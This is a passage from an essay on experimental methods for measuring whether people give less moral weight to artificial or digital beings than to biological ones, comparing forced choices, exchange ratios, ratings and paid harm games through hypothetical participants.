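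Huebner asked participants whether beings had feelings instead of stating that they did, so his experiments measure how material affects the capacities people attribute. They can't show whether people give less weight to an artificial being's suffering once they accept that it suffers. In a study with Jesse Prinz, participants read about a scientist who switched off an android and erased its program without asking permission, and they rated this from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (morally forbidden). The average was 3.10 when they had read that the android felt pain and 3.21 when they had read that it had emotions such as hope and fear. Both averages lean slightly towards permissible, despite the stated feelings. But the study included no biological person, so it can't show whether the android's material affected the ratings, and Huebner and Prinz didn't ask participants whether they believed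 the android felt pain.

People may also think the robot in the story lacks feelings because of what it is for. In two experiments, Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan found that people's readiness to say that a simple robot smells things or feels emotions depended on what they assumed about its function. Whether the experience was pleasant or unpleasant made no difference. These experiments again measured which capacities people believed the robot had. If function matters this much, people have an extra reason to doubt that a robot baby built as a training aid feels a bee sting, since a training aid has no obvious need to feel one.

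### Moral judgments of aliens, robots and living creations

Fewer experiments that compare different kinds of being have asked about anything close to moral standing. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) conclude from a series of experiments that ordinary people judge moral standing by two independent cues, experience (the capacity to feel pain and pleasure) and agency (the complexity of a being's thinking and way of life). According to Sytsma, the beings in their work included monkeys and metallic slugs. The slugs are non-human and made of an unusual material, but they also differ from monkeys in species, body and familiarity, so a difference in how people judged the two would not isolate the effect of the metal.

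The finding about two cues affects every row of the grid. An experimenter who states only that a pig and a digital pig feel the same pain leaves their agency unspecified. Readers may imagine the digital pig as a clever program and credit it with more agency, which could hide part of any penalty they give it for its material. Or they may imagine it sitting in a server with nothing to do, while the real pig roots about with its litter, and rate it lower for its impoverished life.

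Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman compared a wider range of beings, but asked about ownership. Their participants read about a person who had paid for or created a being. Participants were less inclined to judge that the person owned the being if it was autonomous, whether it was a human, an alien, a robot or a human-like biological creation. The biological creation is very similar to Watanabe's man-made animal. Comparing it with the robot changes the material while keeping the origin roughly constant, which none of the other experiments described here does.

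Autonomy had a consistent effect across beings, but participants could still have found robots more ownable than biological creations at every level of autonomy. The texts gave the beings the same stated autonomy, which doesn't mean they gave them the same stated feelings. Ownership is also only a rough guide to moral standing, since most people with a dog think they own it but would be outraged if a neighbour kicked it.

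Sari Nijssen and colleagues asked about sacrifice, which is closer to the story of the fire. Mamak quotes their conclusion that people become less likely to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans when they attribute feelings to it. Clara would do the same, and the result is some evidence that doubt about robots' feelings reduces concern for them. But the study compared robots with more and fewer perceived feelings. Each choice was between a robot and a group of humans, who differed from it in species, body, origin and number as well as material. A David who discounts a robot's pain by half and a Frank who ranks humans first would also become more reluctant to sacrifice a robot as they attributed more pain to it.

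### Comparisons still to make

None of these experiments compares a biological alien with an artificial one of equal stated capacities, although the alien row avoids more of the problems than any other. A comparison of three invented species would show more than a comparison of two. The first would have evolved with a body and brain of living cells, the second would have evolved on another planet with a silicon brain, and the third, also with a silicon brain, would have been built by engineers on a third planet. All three would look alike and be equally strange to the participants. If the species that evolved with a silicon brain scored below the one made of living cells, this would suggest that participants object to silicon itself. If only the built species scored lower, they would be objecting to manufacture.

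Participants would also have no reason to suspect that an evolved silicon brain had been trained to imitate feeling, because nobody designed it. But they may call any evolved creature biological, whatever its chemistry. A participant who does so and gives both evolved species full weight has shown that she doesn't mind silicon. She might still give less weight to a being because it isn't alive, and many people who say that biology matters may mean that being alive matters.

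The other missing comparison follows one person over time. In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) imagines a series of operations that gradually replace the neurons of a man called Fred with homunculi, or tiny people. Each homunculus tracks the state its neuron would have been in and sends the messages that neuron would have sent, so the remaining neurons that control Fred's body receive the same signals as before. Cuda considers the objection that at some point an unconscious robot takes Fred's place. The sceptic must then say which operation made the change, though each one replaces very little.

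A survey could describe Anna with none, a quarter, half or all of her neurons surgically replaced by chips, and show each version to a separate group. Each group would rate how much she can suffer and how bad it would be to harm her. She would keep her human parents, face and memories, so species, body, origin and familiarity would change far less than they do between Anna and Beth.

Drastic brain surgery might make people think the original Anna is gone, so another set of groups should read that the surgeons used lab-grown neurons. If replacing all her neurons with lab-grown ones lowered her harm score by 10 points, and replacing them with chips lowered it by 35, then 25 points would be due to the chips. Clara's responses would explain those 25 points if her ratings of Anna's suffering fell as the chips went in. David's harm score would fall even though his ratings of Anna's suffering stayed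 the same.

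## Whether the way of asking creates or hides a penalty

After finding two beings that differ only in their material, an experimenter still has to decide what to ask about them. People with the same beliefs and values can show a large penalty in one question format and hardly any in another.

### Choosing one of two

Suppose two new participants, Irene and Jonas, read the fire story. Irene gives Beth 99% of the weight that she gives Anna. Jonas is certain that simulations feel nothing and gives Beth no weight. If the firefighter can reach only one room, both send him to Anna. A sample of people like Irene would produce the same result as a sample of people like Jonas, with 100% choosing the biological human. The percentage shows how many people favour Anna, but not how much more weight they give her.

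Putting a second Beth in the fire separates them, because Irene would now save the two Beths. Wilks and Caviola (2021) make the same point about animals in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*. Someone who saves one human before one dog may think the human is only slightly more valuable, so the researchers asked 207 children and 222 adults about two sinking boats and varied the numbers on board, up to 100 on one side. Almost all adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, while 71% of the children chose to save 100 dogs over one human.

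Replacing Anna with a being that people value much less would also help. *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (Fischer and Sebo, 2023) describes a firefighter who can save either a biological ant in a physical house or a virtual human in a virtual house. Fischer and Sebo use the case to ask whether rough guides such as cognitive complexity and lifespan are good enough for comparing the welfare of biological and artificial beings. As a survey question, it would reveal more than the choice between Anna and Beth. Irene would save the virtual human, and so would Clara and David, even though each takes 60 points off Beth's score. Anyone who saved the ant would have to give the virtual human almost no weight.

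### When participants can answer "equally"

A forced choice gives Irene no way to say that the two beings matter almost equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) shows how much this can distort the results. The paper responds to the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people online decided whom a self-driving car should kill. When Bigman and Gray made people choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% saved the women. When they let another group choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did.

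The same could happen with Anna and Beth. In the alien study by Caviola and colleagues, 43.2% of participants told a human rescuer to flip a coin, and a forced choice would have made them pick a side.

However, the wording of the equal option also affects how many people choose it. In a published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine experiment, point out that Bigman and Gray's other two options mentioned killing, while the equal one did not. They suggest that the equal option could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The share remained high for gender, at 92.6%.

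Awad and colleagues also asked 585,531 users to set sliders showing how much each consideration should matter. The midpoint, which meant treating both sides equally, was the most common position for gender and fitness, but not for humans versus pets, where users clearly favoured humans. So people who favour one kind of being will say so even when they can easily choose equality. The exception was social status. Users' choices in the dilemmas favoured high-status victims, but they set the slider to equal treatment, and Awad and colleagues suspect an implicit bias that people would not want anyone to act on. Participants could likewise favour Anna in a quick choice and then declare her equal to Beth when the survey offered that option.

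A coin flip between Anna and Beth would also be hard to interpret. Paulo and Bigman argue that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways. One participant may think that the two women are worth the same. Another may believe that Anna is worth more, but that rescuers should not rank victims. A third may be unable to compare them. Fischer and Sebo mention the view that each form of life can be assessed only by its own standards, and someone who held it could not say which woman is worth more.

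A follow-up question about whether to save one Anna or two Beths would also help here. People who think Anna and Beth are worth the same should save the two Beths. Those who still want to flip a coin meant something other than equal worth when they first chose to flip one.

### How many Beths are worth one Anna

An exchange ratio measures the strength of a preference, so it avoids the main weakness of a forced choice. For a participant who simply adds up expected suffering, the ratio again depends on b, the chance she gives to Beth's feelings being real, and w, the weight she gives them if they are:

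n = 1 / (b × w)

Clara (b = 0.4, w = 1) and David (b = 1, w = 0.4) both have a ratio of 2.5. The ratio depends only on the product of b and w, so even a perfectly accurate ratio cannot be used to distinguish doubt from a discount on the material.

The calculation can still show whether a given amount of doubt is enough to explain a ratio. In the 2024 American survey of digital humans, the average rating of their capacity to suffer was 53.7 out of 100. If that is read as a 54% chance that they can suffer, and their suffering is given the same weight as a biological human's (w = 1), the ratio is 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9. This is far below the ratio of about 1,000 that O'Toole quotes second-hand. To reach 1,000, participants would have to give a digital human's suffering about one five-hundredth of the weight of a biological human's.

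But respondents used the survey's slider to rate how capable of suffering digital humans would be compared with typical humans, which is a question of degree, not probability. Fischer and Sebo separate the likelihood that a being has any welfare from how much welfare it can have. Someone who answers 54 may think there is a 54% chance that Beth suffers just as Anna does, or may be certain that Beth suffers about half as much.

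A participant who adds up expected suffering gets a ratio of 1.9 whether the discount reflects doubt that Beth suffers or a belief that she suffers less, but the distinction matters a great deal for others. Under the 67% confidence threshold that Dreksler and colleagues found, a person who puts the chance that Beth suffers at 54% would not give up Anna for any number of Beths, whereas a person who is certain that Beth suffers half as much as Anna would do so for two.

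Attitudes to risk can also raise the ratio. Presumably either all digital humans like Beth can feel or none can, so however many Beths Clara saves, her chance of saving someone who feels stays at 40%, and there is a 60% chance that she saves nobody and lets Anna die. If she wants above all to be sure of saving someone, she will always choose Anna. Fischer and Sebo mention both precautionary and expected-value principles for acting under uncertainty, and a participant's ratio depends on which kind she follows. So the earlier conclusion, that doubt alone could produce a ratio of 1,000 only in someone nearly certain that digital humans cannot feel, holds only for people who maximise expected welfare.

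The number of beings needed to balance the scales also depends on what happens to each one. In an illustration by Fischer and Sebo, an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it can be is at −0.09, and an ant that is 50% as badly off as it can be is at −0.0045, so 20 such ants are as badly off in total as the elephant. If the elephant and the ants were all as badly off as possible, it would take 100 ants. Likewise, a participant who imagines that Anna will burn to death in agony while Beth's computer simply switches off might ask for a great many Beths without discounting anybody's suffering.

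Finally, a few extreme answers can dominate an average. If 99 people would trade at two Beths and one would trade at 100,000, the mean ratio is about 1,002 and the median is two.

### Reading a ratio of 1,000

A ratio of 1,000 has at least five possible explanations, and a different follow-up question would help to identify each.

| Explanation | What the participant thinks | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
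| Real penalty | Beth suffers, but her suffering counts for very little | Ask how sure she is that Beth suffers |
| Near-certain disbelief | Simulations almost certainly feel nothing | Ask whether to save one Beth or ten when no biological being is in danger |
| Refusal to trade | No number of simulations could justify letting a human die | Offer "no number would be enough" as an answer |
| Insensitivity to large numbers | A thousand simulations seem much the same as a hundred | Ask some people about 100 and others about 100,000 |
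| Highest answer offered | She would have gone higher | Give different groups different maximums |

Participants could well refuse to make trades involving humans. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* notes that people often treat human life as sacred, and that putting it in statistical or monetary terms can seem callous. But a participant who refuses to put a number on Anna's life should find it easier to put one on a pig's, as the vaccine experiment that Kahane and Caviola review suggests. Yet the reported ratio for digital pigs is about the same as for digital humans, so refusal to trade is less likely to be the main explanation.

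The human and pig comparisons are very different, yet both produced the same round figure of 1,000, which also raises a suspicion about the number itself. It may have been the top of the answer scale. Alternatively, participants may have chosen between one biological being and a fixed group of 1,000 digital ones. In that case, the researchers would have set the number, and the true ratio for many participants could be far higher.

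Wilks and Caviola's scoring has a ceiling. A choice between one being and x others counts for log₂(2x) points, so saving one human over 10 dogs adds about 4.3 points and saving one over 100 adds about 7.6. The logarithm keeps the choice with the largest group from dominating the score. Anyone who always saves the humans gets the maximum of 14.96 points, whether they would switch at 101 dogs or not even at a million.

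Ratings suggest a much smaller penalty. In the American survey, harming a digital human scored 44.4, against 100 for a typical human. Taken literally, these scores mean that harming about 2.3 digital humans is as bad as harming one biological human. Differences in the participants and the descriptions may explain part of the gap between 2.3 and 1,000, but the format probably matters a lot. A person who thinks Beth is worth a thousandth of Anna would have to move the slider almost to zero, and few people do that kind of arithmetic when they use a slider.

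The same discrepancy appears when both beings are biological. The survey's participants rated harming a chimpanzee at 83.9, which implies that about 1.2 chimpanzees equal one human, yet nearly all of Wilks and Caviola's adults put one human before 100 dogs or pigs. The animals differ, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap. People may think that hurting an animal is almost as bad as hurting a person and still put the person first when they have to choose. Caviola and colleagues use "value" to cover greater weight in a cost-benefit calculation, rights that take precedence and stronger duties to help. A choice about whom to rescue could reflect any of these, whereas a rating of harm leaves out the duty to help. A large ratio for digital humans is therefore weak evidence of a special penalty for being digital unless the same participants give much smaller ratios for biological non-humans.

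### When money is at stake

Participants give up nothing in hypothetical choices, so some researchers use real money. In one example, the AI Harm Game, players could earn a small bonus by harming a chatbot that then described its pain. The version in *Moral Concern for AI* used GPT-4o, which expressed gratitude when players declined the money. Players chose harm in an average of 1.4 out of three rounds, so they declined the money slightly more than half the time.

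Some participants refused to harm the chatbot even though participants generally doubted that AIs can suffer. Concern for its moral standing may not fully explain these refusals. Players in the version that Caviola reports cited bad character as a reason, and others may have wanted to avoid reading the pleas. In the game with GPT-4o, participants who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI, as one would expect if the game partly measures the player's character.

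Participants also became less willing to harm the AI in later rounds. The pleas may have moved them, or harming it once may have satisfied their curiosity. If it was curiosity, the first round overstates people's indifference to the AI.

The charity decisions in *Substratism* probably err in the other direction, because donors may think that no AI suffers today. Donors also decide at a distance, while players in the game face a partner that responds to them. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people gave humans less priority over animals when asked to think emotionally rather than deliberatively. They suggest that people like animals emotionally but give humans higher moral status when they deliberate. The same effect could benefit an AI that begs for mercy, but not an AI charity on a list.

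The game cannot measure a substrate penalty without a biological partner for comparison, and the abstract of *Moral Concern for AI* mentions only the AI. Compared with the AI's average of 1.4 rounds, the gap would be 1.2 rounds if players would harm a human stranger in 0.2, and zero if they would harm a fish in 1.4. A fair comparison is hard to arrange because no ethics board would let participants cause a person real agony for a bonus. Researchers could show everyone the same written pleas and tell half of them that a person had typed them, but those players might assume that the person was acting.

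The size of the bonus also matters because, as with the forced choice, a player who turns down ten cents shows only that avoiding the harm is worth at least ten cents to her. Researchers could offer different groups different amounts to find the bonus at which half of the players harm their partner, then compare that bonus for AI and animal partners.

### A set of questions for Anna and Beth

Researchers already combine several measures when they study attitudes to animals. The first measure in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, an overview by Sentience Institute, asks people to select the entities for which they feel morally obliged to show concern. Like a forced choice, it records a yes or no rather than a degree. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* uses a better combination, though it mainly studies AI models rather than people. The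 researchers gave the models the Speciesism Scale, the sinking-boat dilemmas with varying numbers, and dilemmas in which a human and a chimpanzee had matched mental abilities, and compared their answers with those of people. Of the two kinds of dilemma, only the boat dilemmas measure strength of preference, and they don't match the minds.

A study of Anna and Beth would need to present both in the same question, and to ask separately how likely Beth is to suffer at all and how much she would suffer if she could. It should also ask participants for an exchange ratio, assuming that Beth certainly suffers. Another useful question comes from Fischer and Sebo, who imagine a virtual human, Fob, with a severed virtual artery, and a biological human, Jeff, with a paper cut. Asking whom to treat first uses the severity of the injuries to measure how much weight participants give each being, so they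 don't have to trade one life for a thousand.

The table shows how four people would answer. Kate, who is introduced here, accepts that Beth suffers exactly as Anna does but would never let a biological human die to save simulations.

| Question | Clara | David | Jonas | Kate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Beth to suffer? | 40% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Save Anna or Beth? | Anna | Anna | Anna | Anna |
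| How many Beths are worth one Anna? | 2.5 | 2.5 | No number | No number |
| How many, supposing that Beth certainly suffers? | 1 | 2.5 | 1, if he can suppose it | No number |
| Save one Beth or ten? | Ten | Ten | Doesn't matter | Ten |
| Treat Beth's severed artery or Anna's paper cut? | Beth's artery | Beth's artery | Anna's paper cut | Beth's artery |

Clara and David differ only in the first and fourth rows. The first row relies on people reporting their beliefs accurately, and the fourth relies on them reasoning from a premise they may reject. Researchers should also vary the order of questions between participants, since earlier answers can influence later ones.
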